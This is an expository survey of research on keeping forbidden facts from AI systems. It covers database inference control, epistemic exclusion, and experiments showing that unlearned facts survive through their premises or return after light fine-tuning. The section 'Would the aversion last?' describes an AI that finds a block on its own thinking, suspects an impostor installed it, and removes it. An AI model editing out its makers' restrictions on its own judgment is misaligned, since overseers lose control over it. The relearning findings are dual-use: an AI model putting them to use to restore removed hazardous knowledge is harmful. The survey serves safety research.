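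Lying fails when both answers are secret and the user knows it. In *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Bonatti call these cases secrecies and distinguish them from potential secrets, where only one answer is sensitive. If an employer must not learn whether an applicant has cancer, but knows that the censor always lies about it, the employer can reverse the answer. The censor can still protect the secret by refusing everyone an answer.

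Biskup also describes a censor that combines lying and refusal. It tells the truth unless that would reveal a secret. If it would, the censor lies, and it refuses to answer only if the lie would reveal a secret too.

In Biskup's framework, refusal and lying both guarantee that, as far as the user can tell, each secret might be false, but only refusal also guarantees that every answer the user gets is true. Biskup and Weibert point out that this matters in a hospital, where doctors and nurses rely on the records to choose medication. Lying hides the fact that there is anything to hide, but the censor has to keep its lies consistent with one another and with what the user knows. In *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, Biskup (2000) found that when users don't know what is secret, refusal can protect the same secrets and give more useful answers. Refusal also seems the better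 choice for an AI. An AI that lied about one chemical reaction would have to keep lying about anything that would expose the first lie, and a student or a safety officer might act on any of those lies.

These guarantees require much more control than a developer has over a chatbot. For databases with tables and general rules, Biskup restricts questions to a class of sentences for which a theorem prover always finishes, though it can be slow. People who talk to a chatbot in English don't limit themselves to such sentences. The censor also keeps a separate log for each user. If one person asks about Lisa's arm and another about her leg, both get a truthful answer, and together they can deduce the secret. With a public chatbot, one person with two accounts could do the same.

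### Hiding some of the premises

Another remedy is to hide premises as well as the conclusion. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) studies systems in which each kind of data has a secrecy level and each user has a clearance. Suppose salaries are top secret, ranks are only secret, and everyone of the same rank earns the same. An employee with a secret clearance knows her own rank and salary, so she can look up who else has her rank and deduce what they earn.

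The remedy is to make ranks top secret too. In general, if some kinds of data together determine another, at least one of them must be classified at least as high as the conclusion. Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that if each rule meets this condition, no chain of rules leaks either, so nobody has to list everything that follows from the rules. This cuts out a premise, but only for users with a low clearance. The payroll office can still see the ranks. A developer could similarly keep some biology in a model for vetted virologists and leave it out of the public version.

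Choosing what to hide is hard if the developer wants to lose as little as possible. Su and Ozsoyoglu showed that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof starts from another NP-complete problem, the hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest items that include at least one from each of several groups. If the groups are the minimal premise sets for a forbidden fact, this is the problem of finding its smallest cut. Su and Ozsoyoglu nevertheless used an exact algorithm, because they expected most databases to have few rules for deducing one fact from others, but general knowledge has far more.

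Stickel (1994), in *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading*, adapted a theorem-proving procedure to search for the least burdensome solution. *Minimal Data Upgrading to Prevent Inference and Association Attacks*, by Dawson, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, presents an algorithm that guarantees only that lowering any of the secrecy levels it assigns would cause a leak. If rank and department together reveal salary, hiding either is enough, and the algorithm picks one without checking which is less burdensome to hide. In return, it runs quickly for the usual systems of secrecy levels. That seems a sensible compromise for an AI developer too, though the developer would still need a list of the rules by which some facts reveal others.

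### What users know from elsewhere

Both the censor and the secrecy levels depend on knowing what outside information users can combine with the data, and nobody can list all of it. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let users learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without that access. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet this standard for every piece of outside information a user might have.

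In her example, a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and a person's exact height is a secret. Someone has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They can infer little about her height from this alone, but if they also look up the average, they can work it out exactly, whether or not Gross is in the database.

The proof generalises this example. Suppose a database is about to publish the digit 7, which outsiders can't predict. Somebody who has seen the data wants to pass a secret digit, 5, to a friend. They add the two digits, get 12, and give the friend the last digit, 2. The friend learns nothing from the 2 alone, since every secret digit is still equally likely. But once the database publishes the 7, only 5 fits. The same method works for any secret and any way of cleaning up the data, as long as the release is unpredictable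 enough to mask the secret. A release that users could predict completely would be safe, but there would be no reason to publish it.

Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. No key can separate the users of a database or a public chatbot from its attackers, since they may be the same people. A censor who knew the remark about Gross could refuse to give the Lithuanian average, but could not refuse every answer that would reveal a secret when combined with some remark, because that would rule out almost every useful answer.

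The helper in the proof already knows the secret, so the theorem doesn't show that such leaks are common. It shows only that a developer can't guarantee they will never happen.

Dwork instead proposed differential privacy, a relative promise that any given disclosure will be almost as likely whether or not a particular person's data is in the database. This protects people from the consequences of taking part. It wouldn't hide Gross's height, because the average hardly depends on any one woman. It also wouldn't help to hide a banned fact that follows from general knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, because the fact doesn't depend on any individual's record.

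### An AI that would rather not know

Perhaps the AI itself could prefer not to reach the forbidden conclusion, as in the epistemic exclusions Yudkowsky imagined. He worried that an AI that predicts everything except what is in your basement would build a substitute for the missing model, because what is in the basement affects things outside it that the AI has to predict.

Suppose there is an even chance that you have a large freezer down there. If you do, there is a 90 percent chance that your electricity bill is high and, independently, a 90 percent chance that you buy meat in bulk. If you don't, each chance is 10 percent. When the AI sees a high bill, the best estimate of the chance that you buy meat in bulk is

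0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

because the high bill makes a freezer 90 percent likely. An AI that knew nothing of the connection would say 0.5.

The AI could reach 0.82 without representing a freezer, by learning that high bills go with bulk meat. This is easy with two clues, but 50 clues, such as a hum through the floor or a visit from a repairman, form 1,225 pairs to connect. It is much simpler to use one on-or-off variable that makes all 50 clues more or less likely. Even if the AI doesn't call this variable a freezer or place it in a basement, anyone who can read the variable can tell with high confidence whether you have a freezer.

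Yudkowsky presented this as an intuition, not a proof, and an AI might settle for a clumsier set of connections. But the more things the AI has to predict, the stronger the pressure to form a substitute. The developer can relieve that pressure only by accepting worse predictions about whatever the basement affects, for example by letting the AI say 0.5 about the meat, which it can do without the variable.

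An AI that avoids a subject also has to know what to avoid. Yudkowsky asked whether the mathematician would have to ignore casting out nines whenever it saw the number 333. It would then have to recognise that the trick was about to settle the forbidden question. This is a smaller problem than a blocker that contains *p*, because the AI needs to know only the question, not the answer. But it must avoid evidence for either answer. If it avoided only calculations about to show that 333 is not prime, it could learn the answer by noticing when it avoided one, just as the employer learns from a refusal.

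### Would the aversion last?

An AI that can examine and change itself might remove the aversion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes how. In its example, developers have built an AI slightly smarter than themselves and blocked it from thinking about distant alien superintelligences, for fear that one could manipulate the AI just by being thought about. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a bandit whose delayed replies suggest that he may not be on Earth. It sees a resemblance to its own position, since it can't be sure who its makers are. Then it notices that its thinking stops whenever it turns to alien superintelligences.

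The most likely explanation for the block is the true one, that the AI's makers installed it to protect the AI. But an alien superintelligence that had already manipulated the AI might have installed the block and be posing as its makers. The AI wants to serve its real makers, so it feels obliged to remove the block and check. After that, it has to rely on defences against manipulation that it built itself, and the developers' effort is wasted. The essay's author calls such exclusions "metastable", meaning that they last until something disturbs them. He or she would prefer to give the AI sound defences of its own, but admits to having no idea how.

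This is one informal scenario, and the author concedes obvious objections to generalising from it. For it to happen, the AI must be able to find and edit the block, and must prefer removing it to asking its makers about it. The AI must also be held back only by the block, not by a real wish to stay ignorant. An AI with that wish would count gaining the knowledge as a reason to keep the block. It might still decide that the risk of serving an impostor was worse, so the wish would have to be strong enough to outweigh its other goals in situations nobody foresaw.

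When people demanded a perfect exclusion, Yudkowsky replied that it only has to be good enough for its purpose. This reply works well against the substitute model, because a developer can accept some loss of accuracy about electricity bills. It helps less against distrust, because an AI that removes the block removes all of it.

The AI's suspicion in the essay also depends on what the block covers. Yudkowsky gave distant superintelligences as one practical reason for excluding a subject, while the essay argues that even an AI with one narrow task would be strongly driven to think about them. A superintelligence could have both a motive and the means to hide itself, so an AI that found a block on that subject would have grounds to suspect that a superintelligence had put it there. An AI that found a block on the contents of your basement would have much less reason to think that anything in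 the basement had put it there.

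## What happens when a fact is unlearned but its premises are kept?

When developers unlearn a fact, they usually train the model to stop producing it but don't target its premises. If the premises survive, the fact can still be deduced. Researchers have tested this on language models since 2024, first with invented families and later with facts about real companies and fictional wizards. They found that many premises survive, but unlearning accidentally damages many others.

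### A test with invented families

Wu and colleagues devised the first test of whether an unlearned fact can still be deduced. They call unlearning superficial if the facts the model retains still imply the unlearned fact, and deep if they do not.

To unlearn a fact deeply, a developer has to remove both the fact and a cut. Call a set of facts *D* a minimal deep unlearning set if removing *D* is enough and no member of *D* is spare. There may be several such sets. Wu and colleagues compare *U*, the facts a method removed, with whichever set it came closest to removing:

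recall = |*U* ∩ *D*| / |*D*|.

Recall is therefore the share of *D* that unlearning removed from the model, so a high value is good. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside *D* that remain in the model.

Suppose a model knows only that Camila's husband is Xavier, that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and that Camila's child is Wyatt. The third fact is the target. The two minimal sets each contain the target and one of the other facts. Removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. Removing the marriage as well makes both scores 1. Removing all three facts gives a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

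The test used a network of 100 fictitious people. It had 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts (a birth year, a birthplace and a job for each person) and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. Facts in such a network can be deduced in many ways. A model that forgets that Camila's husband is Xavier can still deduce it from the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila. Deeply unlearning one fact can require removing more than ten.

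Wu and colleagues taught all the facts to four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion weights, then tried to unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time. They used four methods:

- gradient ascent, which makes the target less probable;
- negative preference optimization (NPO), a more restrained relative that limits how far the model drifts from the original;
- task vectors, which overtrain a copy of the model on the target and then subtract the resulting change in the weights;
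- Who's Harry Potter, which makes a similar subtraction from the output probabilities.

Each method has a setting that makes it remove more or less, so they tried a range of strengths.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy for any of the four models. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest. At the strengths where its recall reached 0.8, its accuracy averaged 0.77, so unlearning one fact also removed almost a quarter of the model's other facts. Removing only the target fact was much easier, and gradient ascent did that without a significant loss of accuracy.

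A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. If *D* has ten members and a method removes eight of them, the target is still deducible, because all ten must be removed to prevent the deduction. The latest version of the paper adds an extra measure of success at deep unlearning, called Success-DU, and a second dataset of real-world facts that can be deduced in one step. The conclusion is still that current methods either fail to unlearn deeply or remove too many unrelated facts.

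Some of the 48 rules are only probable, but the test treats them all as strict. It also misses evidence that makes a fact likely without fitting any rule.

### Facts that models learned from real text

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed rules with a judge to include that weaker evidence. In its example, a model that has unlearned who runs a company may still know that a certain person oversees the company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. No rule establishes that such a person must be the chief executive, but most readers would guess it.

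From YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts built largely from Wikipedia, they chose 200 target facts that each model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, demonstrably knew. After unlearning the targets, they collected the supporting facts from the model itself. Starting from the subject of a target, they used the database to find possible relations to nearby people, places and things, and asked the model whether each relation held. The model could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", and they kept only the facts it affirmed with enough confidence. They then repeated the questions from each newly connected item, up to three steps from the start.

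A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acted as the judge. It was instructed to use only the collected facts and rate from 0 to 5 how confidently the target could be inferred. Effectiveness is the average proportion by which unlearning lowers this rating, so a fall from 4 to 3 counts as 0.25. Wei and colleagues also had three PhD students rate the supporting facts for 50 targets, and their ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. Where they differed, the students had often missed a path among 50 to 100 facts, while the judge had sometimes missed a multi-step inference.

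The experiment covered 40 combinations of model, unlearning method, training technique and wording. In all 40, unlearning looked less effective when the judge was given the supporting facts than when it was given only the model's confidence in the target fact. Wei and colleagues report that effectiveness fell by at least 20 percent in most cases and by over 30 percent in more than half.

Those percentages overstate the effect, because the largest ones come from cases where unlearning had barely worked. With gradient ascent on Qwen, for example, effectiveness went from −0.020 to −0.093, which counts as a 365 percent drop even though neither figure shows any forgetting. In more than half of the 40 combinations, the drop was less than 0.1 on a scale where complete forgetting scores 1. The result for NPO on Qwen with LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, is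 more informative. Effectiveness there fell from 0.389 to 0.244, so more than a third of the apparent forgetting disappeared once the judge could reason from related facts.

One of the targets was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. Wei and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and 1 for an even split between two answers. Unlearning raised the entropy of the target from 0.252 to 1.127, which put it over their limit of 1 for a fact the model still knows. But the model kept two related facts:

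| Fact | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| B+H Architects created Brookfield Place | 0.252 | 1.127 |
| B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties | 0.134 | 0.512 |
| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.110 | 0.441 |

The judge inferred the first fact from the last two. This is a good guess but not a deduction, because a property company owns many buildings, and an architect known for working with it may not have designed this one. Both facts could be true and the target false, so the closure proof doesn't require a developer to remove either of them. Someone who wants the target kept secret would still be unhappy that it can be guessed.

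Unlearning only the target fact also made the model less sure of both supporting facts, but the judge could still deduce the target from them. If all the model's remaining doubt was about one other answer, an entropy of 0.134 means about 98 percent confidence and 0.512 means about 89 percent.

### Using the forgotten fact in another question

A different kind of test asks whether the model still uses a fact that it no longer states. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods on three datasets this way. Suppose a model has unlearned that Prince Charles's son is Prince William. They ask four kinds of related question:

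- the same question in other words;
- the same question with another name for Charles;
- the reverse question, who William's father is;
- a question that needs the forgotten fact as a step, such as when Prince Charles's son has his birthday.

Existing unlearning methods generalized poorly when tested. The unlearned models could still recall paraphrased answers, and their intermediate layers, the stages of calculation between the question and the answer, still held the target facts.

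The birthday question works in the opposite direction to the tests with Camila's family, because it uses the forgotten fact as a premise instead of a conclusion. A model has to identify the son before it can give his birthday, so one that answers correctly has probably kept the fact and only stopped stating it. In that case, even superficial unlearning has failed. The reverse question is closer to the problem of deduction. If the model still knows that William's father is Charles, it has kept a premise from which the forgotten fact follows in one step.

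Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy called PERMU, which adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the subject, such as "Prince Charles", so that the model can't retrieve the fact. It then compares the model's word probabilities with and without the noise, and trains the model to lower the probability of every word that depended on the fact. This makes several phrasings of the answer less likely at once. They report improvements of up to 50.40 percent in forgetting the targets and 40.73 percent in forgetting the related questions. PERMU removes a single fact more broadly, but it doesn't look for the other facts that imply it.

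### Search, verify and cut

*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published in September 2026, describes a method called Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC). It finds the premises that a particular model contains, chooses a cut, and applies an ordinary unlearning method to the target and the cut. In the paper's example, from the Harry Potter novels, a model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

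The search starts at Ron and looks for a chain of relations to Ginny. DUMIC prompts the model for facts about Ron and records every name in the answer. It also applies the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates the activity in a model's intermediate layers into words, to find names that the model has represented but not mentioned. It then prompts the model for how each name is related to Ron, if at all. It repeats this process from each new name, up to a fixed number of steps. At the last step, it checks only whether the current name is related to Ginny, which saves a lot of time. The search takes about 80 seconds per target.

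A path from Ron to Ginny may not imply anything about whether they are siblings, since it might only show that they both know Hagrid. So DUMIC uses a language model to check whether the facts on each path together support the target, and discards the paths that don't. It then turns each remaining fact into a multiple-choice question with "Unknown" as one option, and keeps only the facts whose questions the original model answers correctly and confidently.

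Finally, DUMIC chooses which facts to remove. It gives each fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, then finds the cheapest set that breaks every path. Suppose that the model's confidence in the four facts about Ron and Ginny's parents is as follows:

| Fact | Cost |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.8 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.9 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.7 |

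One path goes through Arthur and the other through Molly, so a cut must include a fact from each path. The minimum cut consists of the second and fourth facts and has a weight of 1.5. After a perfect removal, the model would not know that Ron and Ginny are siblings, or who Ginny's parents are. The Weasleys also have five other children, and if the model knows that each of them is a sibling of both Ron and Ginny, there are five more paths, so the cut must contain at least seven facts.

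Confidence is a crude measure of a fact's importance. A model may have low confidence in a fact that matters a lot to its users, and DUMIC would remove that fact before a trivial one in which the model has high confidence. A developer could replace confidence with another measure of importance without changing the rest of the method.

Su and Ozsoyoglu's work on databases suggests that finding the smallest cut is NP-complete in general. DUMIC avoids this difficulty by treating every derivation as a chain of facts that leads from the subject of the target to its object. Standard network algorithms can then quickly find the smallest cut that breaks every chain. This works for family relationships and company ownership, but not for a fact like "333 is 9 × 37", which follows from general rules about all numbers, or for a laboratory procedure that someone could work out from general chemistry.

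The main experiment unlearned 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels, chosen because they had the most supporting paths. It used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, Google's Gemma4-31B and five unlearning methods. With NPO on Gemma, plus further training on facts to be retained, the results were:

| Facts unlearned | Effectiveness | Local knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
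| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Targets and the cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

Effectiveness measures how far the supporting paths have been broken. Local knowledge is the share of nearby facts outside the supporting paths on which the model gives the same answer as before. Reasoning is the model's score on a general test of difficult problems.

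Removing all the supporting facts broke almost every path, but it also changed the model's answers to about 80 percent of the questions about nearby facts. The cut kept most of the model's knowledge of nearby facts and broke more paths than removing the targets alone. It broke fewer paths than a perfect cut would, because the search missed some of them. On Gemma, DUMIC found 1,376 verified paths, while a search of a reference network built from the text of the novels found 2,794.

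The cut was more effective than target-only removal with all five methods and both models. However, removing all the supporting facts sometimes broke the model. When gradient ascent or NPO removed them from Gemma without any facts to retain, local knowledge and reasoning both fell to zero. Effectiveness was a perfect 1.000 because the model could no longer answer anything, including questions about the premises.

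The method also did worse with more targets. On Qwen, average effectiveness over the five unlearning methods fell from 0.9913 with 50 targets to 0.9152 with 100 and 0.7294 with 200. A simplified form of NPO, one of the five, fell from 0.9962 to 0.4852. One possible explanation in the paper is that the search found a smaller share of the paths for the additional targets. The targets were added in order of how many paths they had, so the larger sets also contained different kinds of facts, and it is hard to say how much of the decline comes from the number of targets. A subject such as virology contains far more than 200 facts, so a developer who wanted to ban a whole subject would need a method that did not get worse as the list grew.

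### What the scores measure

None of these effectiveness scores directly measures whether the unlearned model can deduce the forbidden fact. Wu and colleagues used a computer program to apply the rules to the facts the model retained, and Wei and colleagues used o4-mini to draw the inferences. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* checks before unlearning that each path supports the target, and afterward measures only whether the model retains the facts on the path.

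For a path *P*, the paper takes the model's confidence in the least certain fact on it, before and after unlearning. If the model now gets any fact on the path wrong, or has no confidence in it, the path scores 1. Otherwise its score is

1 − (confidence after / confidence before).

For example, if the weakest fact drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the path scores 0.5. The overall score is the average of the targets' scores, and each target's score is the average of its path scores.

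The target isn't on any of these paths, so a method that removed the target and changed nothing else would score 0, the same as no unlearning. In the table for Gemma, the 0.387 for target-only removal therefore measures only damage to other facts. On Qwen, target-only removal scored between 0.555 and 0.839, depending on the method.

A target can also have a high average score and still be deducible. If a target has ten paths and unlearning completely breaks nine, it scores 0.9, but anyone who finds the tenth can still deduce it. An effectiveness of 0.583 could mean that about 58 percent of the targets are safe and the rest untouched, or that every target has at least one path left. For a ban, the number of targets with no surviving path would be more useful.

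Whether these tests are too strict depends on who should be kept from the fact. If a developer wants to keep users from getting it, a capable outside judge is the right stand-in for a user, who can ask the model for the premises and draw the conclusion alone or with another AI. If the aim is that the model itself should not have the fact, surviving premises are only a warning that it may still be able to deduce it. In the Brookfield Place example, the unlearned model still affirmed both supporting facts but was unsure when Wei and colleagues asked it about the target directly. It had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning, so the result doesn't show what it would have concluded if it could have reasoned first.

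The scores also rely on multiple-choice questions, which can mislead. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on questions about hazardous knowledge. Two methods could be equally good at stopping a model from choosing the correct option but differ significantly in how much the model revealed when it answered in its own words. In one example, NPO and a method called RMU both moved the model's choice from the correct option, B, to D, so a multiple-choice test alone would score them equally.

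Wei and colleagues' results show a sign of the same problem. They presented the facts to be unlearned either as plain sentences or as questions with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", the format also used in the test. With gradient ascent on all of Qwen's weights, effectiveness on the same targets was −0.020 for sentences and 0.890 for questions. Wei and colleagues suggest that unlearning with questions acts on specific outputs such as "Yes" and causes abrupt changes in behavior. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore only mean that the model answers "Yes" less often, in which case it could retain more of both the target and its premises than the scores suggest.

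### Why removing one fact damages its premises

Training a language model to forget one fact changes weights that it also uses for other facts. When the model answers "Wyatt Ross" to a question about Camila's child, it relies partly on weights that also help it answer questions about Wyatt, Camila and other people's children. An update that makes "Wyatt Ross" a less likely answer to that question can also make the name less likely after "Xavier Ross's child is", even though that fact is a premise the model is supposed to keep.

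Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The researchers unlearned only family relationships, one at a time. When gradient ascent on the two Llama models reached a recall of 0.8, the models got more than 80 percent of the biographical facts right, but only about 60 percent of the family facts. Accuracy fell most on the facts most like the target, and in a family network those are also the facts that tend to imply it.

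Unlearning sometimes damaged supporting facts much more than nearby facts. Wei and colleagues observe that the supporting facts remain largely intact when the model keeps at least 80 percent of its answers about nearby facts. This is mostly true of Qwen, but there are large exceptions with LLaMA. In one, which used NPO with LoRA, 94 percent of the answers about nearby facts stayed the same but only 6 percent of the supporting facts survived. Part of the reason may be that the measure of nearby knowledge counts any unchanged answer as preserved, including "Unknown" for a fact the model never knew. The judge's ratings fell by only 59 percent in that case, which suggests that a few remaining facts can be enough for a good guess.

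Gemma's results in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* suggest the same pattern. Removing only the targets changed about 7.4 percent of the answers about nearby facts. If supporting facts were equally fragile and failed independently, a path with three of them would break about 21 percent of the time (1 − 0.926³ ≈ 0.21). The measured effectiveness was higher, at 0.387. The comparison is rough because effectiveness also counts partial losses of confidence, and some of the 100 targets probably appear on one another's supporting paths. For example, if Ron's parentage and his relationship to Ginny were both targets, a premise would be removed deliberately.

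Target-only unlearning also tends to weaken some of the premises, which helps a ban. But it weakens facts that the model represents similarly to the target, whether or not they imply it. It might damage the model's knowledge of Wyatt's birthplace, which implies nothing about his mother, and leave intact the wording of a birth certificate that names her. A developer who relies on this accidental damage has to strengthen the unlearning until every premise is gone, which also removes a lot of harmless knowledge.

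### How much other knowledge is lost

The losses can extend well beyond facts about the same people. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards. They called these knowledge holes and excluded any question that the unlearned material could answer.

To search for adjacent knowledge, the researchers took keywords from the harmful text and had a language model write harmless questions about them. For example, if the text explained how to mix two substances into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. To search for latent knowledge, they used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete answer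 or gibberish.

| Unlearning method | Adjacent questions rated 1 | Latent questions rated 1 | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO with retained data | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

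MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. RMU removed material on biology by disrupting the model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text. The other three methods removed answers about topics such as weapons and drugs. Before unlearning, none of the adjacent questions got a rating of 1.

The 98.7 percent failure rate was almost guaranteed to be high, because Ko and colleagues trained the question writer to find failures and kept only the questions that had produced the worst answers. The result shows that an automated search can find dozens or hundreds of such questions, but not how often an ordinary user would ask one. The adjacent questions are a fairer sample, because nobody chose them for their effect on the unlearned model. Even so, between about a third and three quarters of the answers to them were useless. After RMU, the model couldn't give a coherent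 answer to a general question about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

MMLU scores hardly changed despite the damage, and the score for NPO rose slightly. This may be partly because MMLU is multiple-choice, and a model can pick the right option without being able to write a sensible paragraph. Some of the loss did show up on MT-Bench, a standard test with open-ended questions, where the score for gradient ascent with mismatched answers fell from 6.70 to 5.08 out of 10.

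Ko and colleagues also tried to repair that model by training it on the harmless adjacent questions it had failed. One version learned directly from good answers, and the other learned to match the original model's probabilities. Both versions removed the worst failures on those questions, but the training also undid much of the unlearning. The share of harmful answers on the unlearned material rose from zero to 10 percent in the first version and 90 percent in the second.

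They then started again from the original model, adding the failed questions to the material it had to retain during unlearning. This kept harmful answers at zero, but the model failed other questions instead. Over three rounds of repair, the share of adjacent questions with the lowest rating went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6. After each round, a fresh search found new latent questions, and the model gave the worst possible answer to 87 to 95 percent of them.

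## When unlearned hazardous knowledge returns, was it deduced or only hidden?

A little further training often brings unlearned material back, even when the training text is harmless, as Ko and colleagues found when they tried to repair a damaged model. Researchers call this relearning. It is evidence that banning a fact fails unless its premises are removed too only if the model deduced the fact from those premises, rather than recovering knowledge that had been hidden.

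### Three explanations for relearning

Suppose a model unlearns that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. Someone then trains it on other family records, and it names Wyatt again. There are three possible explanations:

- **Hidden:** unlearning stopped the model from stating the fact but left it in the weights, and the further training undid the suppression.
- **Deduced:** the model still had premises such as Camila's marriage and Wyatt's parentage, or picked them up from the new records, and worked the fact out.
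- **Taught again:** the new records stated the fact, or contained a pattern that made it easy to guess.

The return of an unlearned fact supports the closure argument only if the model deduced it from permitted facts. If the fact was only hidden, the developer never removed it, so its return doesn't show whether the model could have deduced it. The same is true if someone taught the model the fact again.

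The two explanations predict different results for facts that nothing else implies, and for a model that never learned the hazardous fact but gets the same further training.

| Explanation | Facts that follow neither from the new text nor from the model's other knowledge | A model that never learned the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Can return | Does not gain it |
| Deduced | Stay lost | Gains it, if it has the same premises |
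| Taught again | Stay lost | Gains it |

More than one of these can happen at once. For example, the training might revive a hidden premise, and the model might then deduce the fact from it.

### WMDP and RMU

Most experiments on hazardous knowledge build on 2024 work by Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues, who introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge, but some look harmless. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, quote a biology question that asks which animal a study of chronic kidney problems used. A high score suggests that a model knows a lot of the surrounding science, not that it can build a weapon.

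The same group introduced RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Let *h*(*x*) be the activity in one of the model's layers when it reads a text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) the activity in the original model. RMU picks a random direction **u** and adjusts the weights in a few layers to make

‖*h*(*x*) − *c***u**‖² + α‖*h*(*y*) − *h*₀(*y*)‖²

as small as possible, where *x* is hazardous text, *y* is harmless text, and *c* and α are settings. The first term pushes the model's activity on hazardous text towards a meaningless pattern. The second keeps its activity on harmless text as it was.

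RMU cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. But the answers may still be in the weights. The formula doesn't include the answers, and it uses the same random direction for every hazardous text, so a model could satisfy it by learning to recognize hazardous text and scramble its own activity, without changing the weights that hold the answers.

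### Training on related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether loosely related public information could bring hazardous knowledge back. They trained Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B to unlearn WMDP's material on biology and cybersecurity. Then they picked 15 questions that the models could no longer answer, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. The paragraphs explained basics, such as what influenza A is, and the researchers made sure that none directly answered a test question.

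The test used 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed, and GPT-4 rated the models' written answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after training on the background text. In a version that used LoRA, Zephyr scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.00 after unlearning with NPO, and 5.08 after the further training, which therefore reversed about five sixths of the drop.

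The background text didn't state the answers, but it might have supplied premises for them, so this test doesn't rule out deduction. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer to ruling it out, using TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They unlearned ten of the authors from a small model, held back the title of one book by each, and retrained the model on some of the questions that didn't mention that title. After training on questions about one invented book, "Promise by the Seine", the model could again name another by the same author, "Le Petit Sultan", which nobody could deduce from the first title. The model recovered the held-back title more than 70 percent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning.

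In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) used only ten unrelated examples to recover most of the hazardous abilities that RMU seemed to have removed.

If models deduced the lost facts from the new text, closely related text should restore them best, because it supplies better premises. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that pattern. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the sets of text differed in size, so some models got more training than others. When they gave each model the same number of updates and took its best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For facts about Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum", the scrambled Latin that designers use as filler, supplies no premises but worked about as well as passages about Harry.

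They then used TOFU again to find what does matter. The unlearned facts were the full names of ten authors, and the test gave an author's birthplace and birth date and asked for the name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as what awards they had won. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test. Retraining on the second set recovered more names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, the first set recovered none of the names, while the second soon brought them back.

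Yoon and colleagues attribute this to a stock phrase, something like "The full name of the author is", that began every answer. Unlearning made the phrase much less likely but affected the name after it less. Training on other names restored the phrase, and the lost names came back with it. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 steps.

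They also gave the same training to a model that had never learned about the ten authors, and it never produced one of their names. They conclude that the retraining text didn't give the answers away, which isn't quite right. One of their examples states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and a test question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a particular date. A person who had just read the example could make a very good guess at the answer. The model still scored zero, so it apparently failed to use a premise it had just been given.

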